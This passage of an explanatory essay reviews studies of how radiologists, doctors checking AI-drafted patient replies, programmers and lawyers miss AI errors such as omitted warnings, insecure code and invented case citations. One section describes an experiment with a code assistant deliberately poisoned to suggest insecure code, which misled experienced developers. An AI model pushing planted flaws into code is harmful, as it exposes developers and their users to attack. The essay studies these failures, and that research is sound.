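The same shift of attention is useful when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Sánchez summarises a Swedish screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that surfaced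 between screening rounds, as missed cancers tend to, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76). The laboratory result therefore describes what happens when this kind of system misses a cancer, not whether screening with AI misses more cancers overall.

### The same advice from an AI and from a colleague

Radiologists might follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine, or because they tend to follow advice in general. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested these explanations in the experiment with AI and human labels that Sánchez describes. The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each diagnosed eight X-rays with written advice, which was wrong in two cases. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants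 believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. An expert's stated distrust of AI is therefore poor evidence that they will catch its mistakes.

Expertise helped only moderately. In the two cases with wrong advice, 27.5% of the radiologists were wrong both times, 28.3% were right both times, and 44.2% were wrong once, so about half of their diagnoses were wrong. Among the other physicians, 41.7% were wrong both times and 17.3% were right both times, so about 62% of their diagnoses were wrong.

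Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were wrong both times "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a type of person. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error in each case, a quarter of them would be wrong both times by chance, which is close to the 27.5% observed. Like the mammogram experiment, this one had no group working without advice.

A later study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice carried an AI label, though they rated its quality almost the same either way. All of the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show whether an AI label makes wrong advice more harmful. The 2021 experiment is still the better evidence on that question. In that experiment, what researchers call automation bias looks much like ordinary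 deference to a colleague.

### Why stronger readers can lose more

Experience reduced the effect of wrong advice in most of these comparisons, but by very different amounts. False marks had no effect on three neuroradiologists, while very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Experience seems to protect readers most when the AI makes a specific claim that they can check against clear evidence, and least when the AI misses something. This is an inference from small studies of different tasks, and confirming it would take an experiment that varied the type of error within one group of readers.

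The apparent protection from experience also depends on whether we measure readers' final accuracy or how much accuracy they lose. Suppose a strong reader finds 80% of a set of subtle cancers alone and 50% with a misleading aid, while a weak reader finds 30% alone and 20% with the aid. The strong reader still finds more cancers with the aid, but loses 30 percentage points, compared with 10 for the weak reader. Dratsch and colleagues compared final accuracy. They could not measure how much each group lost because nobody in their experiment read without AI.

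Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, looked at both gains and losses. They reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without prompts from computer-aided detection, and used regression to estimate how the prompts changed the quality of the decisions. The prompts helped weaker readers and hindered stronger ones. This makes sense if strong readers, working alone, would have found many of the cancers that the software missed. Weak readers would have missed those cancers anyway, so they had little to lose, and the prompts drew their attention to others they would have overlooked.

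Experts can also benefit less from correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a wrong diagnosis after a correct suggestion. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with.

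Average results can hide such differences. If prompts raise the accuracy of 40 weaker readers by two points and lower that of the ten strongest by eight, the average change is zero. A hospital that tested the software on all 50 would conclude that it made no difference, even though its best readers were missing cancers they would have found without it.

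## Doctors checking and rating AI-written answers to patients

A doctor answering patients' messages may get a whole reply already written by AI, whereas a radiologist who sees an AI's mark on a scan still has to read the scan. Patients send these messages through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical records. More than 100 health systems already use AI to help clinicians with them, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The doctor decides whether to send, edit or discard the AI's draft, which is close to a paid rater's job.

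### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

Biro and colleagues simulated doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2025). According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

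Two of these drafts included false statements. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and the other gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts left out an urgent warning, one for a patient with signs of a possible blood clot and the other for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The draft about the child gave general advice about stomach viruses.

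At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error in each of the four faulty drafts. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the errors, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four others edited each draft but left the error in, so an edited message does not prove that a doctor checked its content.

The missing warnings seem to have been only slightly harder to catch than the false statements. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the omission in the child's case. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the four errors, which is about 53 misses in total and leaves an average of about 13 for each of the other three errors. But two errors of each kind are too few to show which kind is harder to catch in general.

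Afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75% called them safe to use and 70% called them accurate. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no such error. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant, as reliable automation did to participants in the cockpit experiments.

The physicians' false-acceptance rate was therefore about 67%, on a familiar task in their own field. The harm the drafts did is harder to estimate because no group wrote replies without them. A physician working alone would probably not have included an outdated vaccination rule, but might still have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach virus.

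### When the error is a missing sentence

In the cockpit research, an omission was a person's failure to act, but here it means information missing from an answer that should contain it. Like a cancer that the AI leaves unmarked, missing information gives the doctor nothing specific to check. *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, makes the same point about doctors who check drafts of their notes. Checking can still work well, and the review cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But someone correcting such a note can often compare it with what the doctor or patient said, while a reply to a patient has no original to compare it with.

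Omissions also make up most of the dangerous errors in AI medical advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 real cases that physicians had sent to specialists for advice. They listed 4,249 possible actions across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and board-certified doctors rated how much good or harm each would do. This let the researchers count both the harmful actions a model recommended and the important ones it left out.

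Advice from 20 language models and four clinical AI tools could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. For comparison, doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

Such a list could also help raters, who would no longer have to think of every missing item themselves. It would not help them notice an action the specialists left out.

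Doctors can also leave things out when they work from AI advice. In a randomised study by the same team, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans with and without AI. They did better with it, but they often omitted the AI's valuable recommendations and still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. A doctor who shortens a draft may likewise remove something the patient needed.

### Lay people and physicians rating medical answers

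In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024; later version in *NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked lay people and physicians to judge answers from doctors and from AI. The researchers took 150 patient questions, with doctors' answers, from the health website HealthTap, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, write a second answer to each.

Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, then rated the accuracy of the AI's answers, knowing that an AI had written them. Each physician gave an answer three points if it was entirely accurate, two if it was debatable or depended on the situation, and one if it contained inaccurate information. The 56% of answers that received at least 10 of the 12 possible points counted as high-accuracy, and the rest as low-accuracy.

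A low-accuracy answer is not necessarily wrong. If three physicians rate an answer as debatable and the fourth rates it as accurate, it gets nine points and falls into the low-accuracy group, even though none of them has found a false statement.

The 300 lay participants, recruited online, were split across three experiments of about 100 people each. Each participant judged ten answers, drawn from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. In the first experiment, participants guessed who had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source. In the third, they saw a randomly chosen source label, which was often false. The table gives the share of answers that participants called valid.

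| Answers | Source hidden | Labelled as a doctor's | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' | 81% | 86% | 80% |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 96% | 95% |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 86% | 88% |

The last row concerns wrong, or at least doubtful, answers. With the source hidden, lay people accepted 87% of the low-accuracy answers and 95% of the high-accuracy ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had screened all 150 AI answers at these rates, they would have approved about 91% of them, and the low-accuracy share would have fallen only from 44% to 42%. The AI label did not make them more careful. A third label, "Doctor assisted by AI", made no significant difference to validity either.

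In the other lay results, which are about general preference, participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when the label named a doctor as the source. When the source was hidden, they found even the low-accuracy AI answers easier to understand than the doctors' (4.48 against 3.97 out of 5). Some doctors on HealthTap wrote in a clipped, untidy style, which may explain why lay people rejected more of their answers. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor began with "No" and explained in rough notes that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to.

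Ten physicians took part. Three of the original four also rated the doctors' answers, knowing who had written what. Six others rated both sets without knowing the source. Three physicians scored each answer, for a maximum total of nine points.

| Physicians' average accuracy score | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden (six physicians) | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Source shown (three physicians) | 8.12 | 7.00 |

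The two groups gave the doctors' answers almost the same score, so they were probably about equally strict, and knowing that an AI had written the other answers probably lowered the scores for those answers. But the groups were very small and made up of different people. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* states in its published abstract that experts found AI answers more thorough and accurate than doctors' answers, but the preprint's scores do not support that claim. Even when physicians did not know the source, they rated the AI answers slightly lower on both accuracy and completeness, though neither difference was significant.

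It is unclear which group of physicians judged the AI's answers more accurately. Those who knew the source may have looked harder and found real errors, or they may have marked down sound answers out of distrust. This uncertainty also affects the lay results, because physicians who knew the source decided which answers were low-accuracy. Physicians who didn't know the source would probably have labeled fewer answers that way.

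The physicians' averages cover all 150 AI answers, good and bad together, so they don't measure how often experts accept a wrong answer. The study has no expert figure to compare with the 87% for lay people. It used both groups as raters but did not compare how well they catch errors.

### Removing an error and scoring an answer

Biro and colleagues measured whether an error was still in the message when the physician sent it. That is what matters to the patient, but it doesn't reliably show what the physician noticed. A physician may delete a false sentence while making a paragraph friendlier, without recognising that it is false, or may see a misspelling and leave it because the meaning is clear. Sending a draft unchanged also takes less effort than correcting it, so a tired or hurried doctor will tend to let errors through.

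An answer's overall rating can hide an error that the rater noticed. Suppose a physician rates the draft about stomach viruses from 1 to 5 on clarity, tone, empathy, factual accuracy and completeness. Every sentence in it may be true and kind, so it gets 5 on the first four. It gets 1 on completeness because it never mentions the emergency. The average is 4.2, which is a good score, even though the reply could lead to the child's death.

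Overall scores can also rise for reasons other than correctness. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated answers to 51 messages from cancer patients and preferred those from two language models run by the hospital to drafts from Epic, a medical records software company. The models' lead was largest in completeness and empathy, and smaller in correctness.

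Physicians' ratings of AI drafts can't substitute for measurements of what they do with those drafts, or vice versa. A physician might rate a faulty draft poorly but still send it at the end of a long day. Another might rate it highly but then correct it, because the message goes out under the doctor's name. To find out how often ratings and actions differ, researchers would have to give the same physicians the same faulty drafts in both tasks.

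### Drafts in working clinics

In real clinics, doctors discard most AI drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies, seven of them in live records systems, and found average rates of use no higher than 20%. In one of the pilots, clinicians used 17.5% of the drafts, and they used at most about one in seven of those (2.6% of all drafts) with little or no editing. In the simulation, by contrast, at least a third of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited.

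In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch university hospital who sent 919 messages. The software did not let them send a draft directly. They started from the draft in 58% of replies, but kept more than about a tenth of its text in only a quarter of all replies. In those replies they kept most of the draft, with a median word overlap of 86%. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret this pattern of use as a sign of safety, but they did not check the messages for errors.

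Editing is a poor substitute for such a check, because much of it has little to do with safety. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) reports on a study in which changes to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but changes to scheduling were far more frequent and took the most time in total. Doctors do correct some factual errors. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors in India who edited answers to cataract patients noticed fasting instructions that suited general but not local anaesthesia, an error that contradicts a cataract surgeon's daily practice.

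Careful reading also uses up the time that the drafts are meant to save. The Dutch clinicians who kept a substantial part of a draft wrote faster than those who started from a blank page, but they spent longer reading first, so both groups took about the same time overall (153 seconds against 157). TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* reports that patients at Columbia University's medical centre got replies 29.5% faster when clinicians used the tool, but that overall response times rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced it. Clinicians may have used the drafts mainly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

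*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) came closest to counting errors in live use. A language model checked 1,570 drafts from Stanford's clinics, of which clinicians had used 132. It flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, so clinicians tended to reject the worse drafts. They seem to have been good at avoiding obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer, a wrong name in the greeting or another patient's data.

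Several subtler errors were slightly more common in the drafts that clinicians used. Most were omissions, such as failing to refer an urgent problem onward or to explain when the patient should seek help. This fits the simulation, in which most physicians let missing warnings through, but the evidence is weak. The largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132. The checker was also unreliable. On 100 drafts that a physician reviewed, it found 58% of the specific errors the physician identified, and more than half of its flags did not match the physician's. It also read the drafts rather than the final messages, so it could not detect whether clinicians added missing warnings before sending.

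## Programmers and the security of code written with AI

Programmers can run AI-written code to see whether it works, whereas a doctor can't test a drafted reply to a patient this way. Running the code exposes many mistakes immediately, because the program crashes or prints the wrong number, but it usually doesn't expose security flaws. An insecure program does everything its author asked for, but it also lets an attacker do something the author never thought of. Ordinary tests use the kind of input honest users would give, so an insecure program passes them.

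AI-written code that works is often insecure. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites results from BaxBench, a benchmark in which AI models write the server side of web applications. Attackers could exploit about half of the programs that worked correctly.

### A connection that never checks the server's name

When a program opens an encrypted connection to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a digital document that ties an encryption key to a server's name. The program should check that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and also that the name on it is the name of the server it meant to reach. These lines of Java check only the issuer:

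```java
SSLSocketFactory factory = (SSLSocketFactory) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault();
SSLSocket socket = (SSLSocket) factory.createSocket("bank.example", 443);
socket.startHandshake();
```

The program connects, and every test against the real bank succeeds. But anyone can get a valid certificate for a website of their own. An attacker who controls the network, say through a public wifi hotspot, can answer in the bank's place with a certificate for a different site. The program accepts it because a trusted authority issued it, and then sends the customer's password to the attacker. Three more lines, placed before the last one, prevent this:

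```java
SSLParameters params = socket.getSSLParameters();
params.setEndpointIdentificationAlgorithm("HTTPS");
socket.setSSLParameters(params);
```

Every line of the insecure version is correct, but a check is missing. As with the warnings missing from the replies to patients, only a reviewer who knows the check should be there will notice its absence.

### Early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks in which security mattered. Thirty-three participants could use Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

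| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its author | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in the language C | 21% | 14% |

The Codex group did worse on four of the five tasks, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The other group had only 14 people, so each of them counts for seven percentage points. In an analysis that controlled for security classes, student status and years of programming, Codex had no significant effect on any single task after correction for testing five tasks. With all the tasks combined, access to Codex roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). Never having taken a security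 class also roughly halved the odds.

The paper's figures for the database task also conflict. In the Codex group, 36% left their program open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text that the database runs as a command. For the group without Codex, the figure is 7% (one person) in the paper's text and 21% (three people) in its table.

On every task, the Codex group rated their answers as more secure than the other group rated theirs. Within the Codex group, people with insecure answers trusted the model more than people with secure answers did. On the folder task, their trust averaged 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5. One participant received a working but insecure function for signing messages, with one line missing. The participant figured out the missing line from the error message, wrote some tests, and submitted the function when it passed them.

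On the encryption task, participants with security experience copied 9.2% of Codex's suggestions, compared with 22.4% among the other participants. On the database task, they copied 6.7%, compared with 25.3%. The two groups barely differed on the other three tasks. Copying less suggests caution, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught.

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, reached a more reassuring result with 58 students, half of whom had a weaker version of Codex. The students had two weeks to write the functions of a shopping-list program in C. The researchers concluded that the assistant did not raise the rate of serious security bugs to more than 10% above that of the unassisted students. In the assisted students' programs, 63% of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted.

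One of those accepted suggestions copied an item's name into a block of memory without checking that it would fit. The code passed the basic tests, which used short item names. A very long name would overwrite the memory next to that block, which attackers can often use to take control of a program.

In a later post, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) warns against taking the result as proof of safety. Programmers make so many mistakes in C without any help that their own bugs may hide the assistant's effect, and the result could reverse for a web application. The results of Perry and colleagues fit this warning, since the Codex group did worse on every task except the one in C.

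### A deliberately poisoned assistant

In both of those experiments, the model's advice was sometimes good and sometimes bad. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with an assistant deliberately trained on insecure code so that it would suggest particular flaws, much as the researchers in Lahore planted errors in diagnostic advice. The 30 participants were professional developers at three companies, with an average of 10 years' programming experience. Ten had an assistant that wrote whole passages of code from a description, ten had one that only completed lines they had begun, and ten had none.

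Twelve of the developers, four in each group, worked mainly in cybersecurity, and Oh and colleagues treat them as security experts. The paper lists each person's results on four possible flaws, so readers can compare the experts with the other developers.

| Assistant | Flaws left by security experts | Flaws left by other developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 16 | 7 of 22 |
| Completes lines | 13 of 16 | 11 of 24 |
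| Writes whole passages | 12 of 16 | 22 of 24 |

The security experts left fewer flaws than the other developers when using the assistant that wrote whole passages, but more in the other two groups, including the one with no AI. Four people per group are too few to show that security experts write worse code, and people who analyse attacks for a living may rarely write database queries. Still, the comparison gives little support to the idea that working in security protects people from insecure suggestions.

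One of these experts had already chosen a secure encryption mode when the program failed for an unrelated reason. While fixing the failure, he accepted the assistant's suggestion of a weak mode without question. He later said he hadn't felt like working out the right key length and had trusted the tool to supply it.

### Professionals using Copilot and Gemini

Two experiments from 2026 used ordinary commercial assistants and larger groups of working developers. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professionals with at least a year of Java experience. Each did one task with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4o, and another without AI. The researchers told participants beforehand that their code would be judged for security as well as function.

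One task was to open a secure connection to a server. All 44 programs worked, but none checked the server's name. Eighteen of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it also used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version. One developer with Copilot and two without it wrote programs that accepted any certificate.

The other task was to let a desktop application count a user's unread emails, with the user's permission. Twenty of 22 developers got this working with Copilot, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 without it, in 62 minutes. No program was fully secure, with or without Copilot, and every one that the researchers examined lacked the same protections against forged requests and stolen login codes.

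Copilot thus left the typical program about as insecure as before but doubled the number of working programs. Because people only use programs that run, an assistant can increase the amount of insecure software in use without making any developer more careless.

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, recruited 159 freelance developers through Upwork. The developers built a small website where users could register, log in and keep a list of links. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. The researchers gave each of the 138 working programs one point for each of five common flaws it avoided.

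| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean security score (out of 5) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Stores passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Open to SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Runs code that a user has typed in | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Accepts requests forged by another website | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Fails to check that input is valid | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The differences in the mean score could be due to chance (p = 0.077). The clearest improvement was in password storage, where the accepted solution is to run each password through a standard function that is hard to reverse. Almost every program was vulnerable to forged requests, with or without AI, and only four developers mentioned doing anything to prevent them.

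Developers with more years of programming wrote more secure code, though it is unclear by how much. The paper reports that an extra standard deviation of experience, about five years, multiplied the odds of avoiding a flaw by 1.43 in its text but by 1.23 in its table. Both estimates are statistically significant. If a typical developer avoids 30% of the flaws, one with five more years of experience would avoid 38% by the larger estimate or about 35% by the smaller, which still leaves most of the flaws in the code.

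Self-reported security experience did not help. Without AI, developers who reported it scored 1.81 and the rest scored 1.80. With paid Gemini, those who reported it did worse, scoring 2.00 against 2.68, though security experience had no significant effect overall. A single course or a hobby was enough to qualify as experience, and 82 of the 138 developers qualified. A company that picks its expert raters by questionnaire could easily end up with a similar group.

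### Misled by the AI, or unaware of the rule

A developer who submits insecure code written by an AI might have made the same mistake without it, so the insecure code alone doesn't show that the AI misled them. The groups that worked without AI show how often developers make the same mistakes on their own.

| Flaw | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption mode (Oh and colleagues, poisoned assistant) | 1 of 9 | 8 of 10 |
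| Open to injected system commands (Oh and colleagues, poisoned assistant) | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Open to SQL injection (Oh and colleagues, poisoned assistant) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| No check of the server's name (Mousavi and colleagues) | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| Insecure password storage (Jost and colleagues) | 19 of 47 | 17 of 91 |

The poisoned assistant's figures are for the version that wrote whole passages of code. It clearly misled developers about encryption modes and system commands, which most developers handled correctly without it. Gemini probably helped developers with password storage by supplying a rule that some would otherwise have missed.

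For SQL injection, looking only at the developers who had an AI assistant can overstate how many flaws the AI caused. Nine developers using the poisoned assistant left this flaw in their code, all after accepting its insecure suggestion, but nine of the ten developers with no assistant wrote the same kind of flaw themselves.

The experiment could not have detected any harm from Copilot on the check of the server's name, because every developer without Copilot left out the check and those with it could not have done worse. We also can't tell whether the developers had never heard of the rule or had just forgotten it. They could all search the web, but a developer who didn't suspect that anything was missing would have had no reason to search.

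This kind of ignorance matters when comparing tiers of raters. A professional programmer is an expert on whether a program works, but may know little more than a lay person about how certificates work. If a company asks lay people and programmers to judge the insecure connection, both groups may approve it, and the programmers would have done so no matter who wrote it or how fluent the explanation was. Making the AI less persuasive would not help them, because they would need to know the rule or work with someone who does.

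### How secure developers thought their code was

Few developers realised that their programs were insecure. On the connection task, only one of the 22 with Copilot and three of the 22 without it disagreed with the statement that they had solved the task securely. On the email task, two with Copilot and five without it disagreed.

Developers could also give a neutral answer, and the share who agreed that they had written secure code does not show the overconfidence that these figures seem to suggest and that Codex seemed to cause in the experiment by Perry and colleagues. On the connection task, 14 of 22 developers agreed when they used Copilot and 17 of 22 agreed without it. On the email task, 17 of 22 agreed when they used Copilot and 14 of 22 without it. Over both tasks, developers therefore believed their code was secure in 31 of 44 cases in each condition. If we treat these answers as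 verdicts on the code, the developers' false-acceptance rate was 70% both with and without Copilot.

Jost and colleagues found only small differences in confidence. Developers rated the security of their own programs at 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with the paid version. However, the average program avoided only about two of the five flaws. Much of the overconfidence in AI-assisted programming therefore seems to be confidence that programmers already had in code that runs.

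### Why the studies disagree

Perry and colleagues found that AI made code less secure, Sandoval and colleagues found little effect, and Jost and colleagues found a small improvement that may be due to chance. According to a summary by Mousavi and colleagues, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot helped on the harder of two problems and made no difference on the easier one. These results don't necessarily contradict each other.

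The experiments used different models, all older than those in use today. Codex often used code libraries described as insecure in their own documentation. Gemini gave some developers outdated advice on passwords, but its users still stored passwords more securely than developers without AI. But better models do not remove the problem. In the most recent experiment, developers who used GPT-5.2 left an average of 13.5 weaknesses in each program before they had any training.

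The choice of task matters at least as much. An assistant can make code less secure only where programmers would otherwise have followed a security rule, and more secure only where it follows a rule they would have missed. Most developers working without AI used a sound encryption mode, so bad suggestions could make many of their programs less secure, but almost none protected their websites against forged requests, so AI could hardly make that problem worse. A researcher could probably make AI appear to help or harm security by choosing which flaws to count.

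The participants also ranged from second-year students to professionals with decades of experience, and the researchers scored their work in different ways. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line and per function. Students who used the AI assistant wrote about 13% more code, so an equal rate per line would still mean more bugs in each program. Mousavi and colleagues looked only at programs that worked or nearly worked, while Perry and colleagues included failed attempts in their percentages.

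Requiring a program to be fully secure is especially strict. If a developer follows each security rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of following all of them is 33% with five rules and 13% with nine. A longer checklist can make the same developer look much worse. Mousavi and colleagues were also strict about what counted as a flaw, since they included programs that didn't specify a protocol version and might have received a safe one by default. But this strictness doesn't explain why none of the programs passed, because every connection program failed to check the server's name and every email program lacked several protections.

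### Experienced reviewers and AI-written code

As AI writes more of the code, programmers spend more time reviewing it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first prompt, even though some had just described the relevant dangers in the interview. Only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out.

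One of these two developers reviewed code for updating a user's profile. The program took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by putting that person's ID in the request. The developer saw this immediately on reading the code. The other learned of a flaw only after asking Gemini whether any security concerns remained. It named an attack that he admitted he hadn't thought of.

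The developers' experience did not predict who would catch a problem, but none had worked for more than five years, so the study provides little evidence about veterans. All but one did only one of the three tasks, each of which had different flaws. The study also did not compare how developers review AI-written code with how they review code written by people. One developer said he was satisfied with the output but would not have been if he were at work. The result is a reason for concern about how people review AI-written code when nothing is at stake, but it can't be used to estimate how many flaws professionals miss on the job.

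Developers' accounts of their own habits are not much more encouraging. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 385 people, 241 of them professional developers, about tools that propose the next edit and let the programmer accept it with a single key. Although 81.1% had noticed security problems in the suggestions, only 12.3% explicitly checked suggestions for security, and 32.0% said they only skimmed them or rarely looked closely. Most respondents had therefore caught some flaws, but they could not report the ones they missed.

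Asking directly about security seems to help. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues, who altered ChatGPT's answers to include insecure code. Developers often accepted this code, including an obsolete method of protecting passwords, but used less of it when the researchers gave them security prompts and guidelines.

Copilot could also fix some security flaws when asked to look for them, but developers rarely asked. In the Copilot experiment, only two of the 44 developers deliberately mentioned security in their instructions. One of them asked for a review, received useful advice about storing credentials, and finished without acting on it. Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the saved conversations and asked Copilot to review the code and improve its security. It corrected the protocol version in 13 of 14 programs. It added the check of the server's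 name in 42% of cases, recommended it in nearly half of the rest, and did neither in about a third of all cases. On the email task, it never mentioned the missing protections against forged requests and stolen codes. Every developer had missed these too, so asking Copilot for a review would not have revealed them.

Training developers to ask for specific protections may do more. In *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) had 12 developers build part of a web application with GPT-5.2, then taught them to state security requirements in their prompts and had them build another. The six developers with at least six years' experience averaged 12.7 weaknesses per program before the training and 10.3 after it. The six with less experience went from 14.3 to 8.2. The total number of critical weaknesses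 fell from 24 to 5.

Some of this improvement may come from practice, because everyone did the trained round second. But the gains were largest for problems that the training had covered, such as controlling who may see or change which data. There were eight weaknesses in how programs handle browser sessions both before and after the training. The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the developers would have introduced the original weaknesses without the model.

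The researchers who reviewed and scored all these programs found flaws that the programmers had missed. They knew what to look for and had time to look. In the Copilot experiment, two reviewers with four years' security experience each worked separately from a list of known mistakes, and their verdicts agreed almost perfectly. Three of the researchers who ran the shopping-list study spent 22 hours reading the students' programs together, or roughly one person-hour for each short program. Few programmers hired to grade a model's code would have that long. Even a review this careful provides reference answers only for the kinds of flaw the reviewers know about, so a program that passes may still contain other kinds.

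## Lawyers, judges and scholars misled by invented citations

Lawyers have filed briefs that rely on court cases an AI made up, and judges have issued orders that cite such cases. Unlike noticing a missing security check in code, catching an invented case takes no special knowledge. A reader can do it in minutes by searching for the case in a legal database. So these incidents mostly show that experts didn't check, and they are weaker evidence about how well experts judge an answer they have examined.

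### How a model invents a case

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which text is likely to come next. Citations to court cases follow a strict format, and a model trained on many of them can write a new one in the same format. Unless the model can search a legal database, it cannot look up whether the case exists, and it may write an invented citation in the same confident tone as a real one.

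In April 2025, lawyers in California filed this invented citation: "Booth v. Allstate Ins. Co., 198 Cal.App.3d 1357, 1366 (1989)". Another lawyer would read it as a 1989 decision in a dispute between someone called Booth and the insurer Allstate, starting on page 1357 of volume 198 of the *California Appellate Reports*, third series, with the quoted words on page 1366. Allstate and the reports are real, but the case does not exist. The record from the federal trial court for central California, C.D. Cal. (2025), includes the lawyers' sworn accounts of how they came to cite it.

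According to the brief, the court in *Booth* wrote that "An insurer cannot assert privilege to shield evidence of bad faith." Privilege is the right to keep certain communications, such as those with a lawyer, secret. The source was false, but when the lawyers rechecked their citations, they reported that other courts had held much the same thing. Expertise helps a reader catch a false statement of the law, but this one was roughly right, so an experienced lawyer might have found nothing odd in the quotation.

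Many legal research tools search a database and give the model the documents they find. But the model still writes the answer, and it can misquote a real case or cite it for something the judges never decided.

### Two law firms and a retired judge

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, the plaintiff accused her insurer of acting in bad faith over a claim and wanted to see internal documents that State Farm called privileged. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an outside expert who handles part of a case. In April 2025 both sides agreed to send him another brief on whether he should inspect some of the documents himself.

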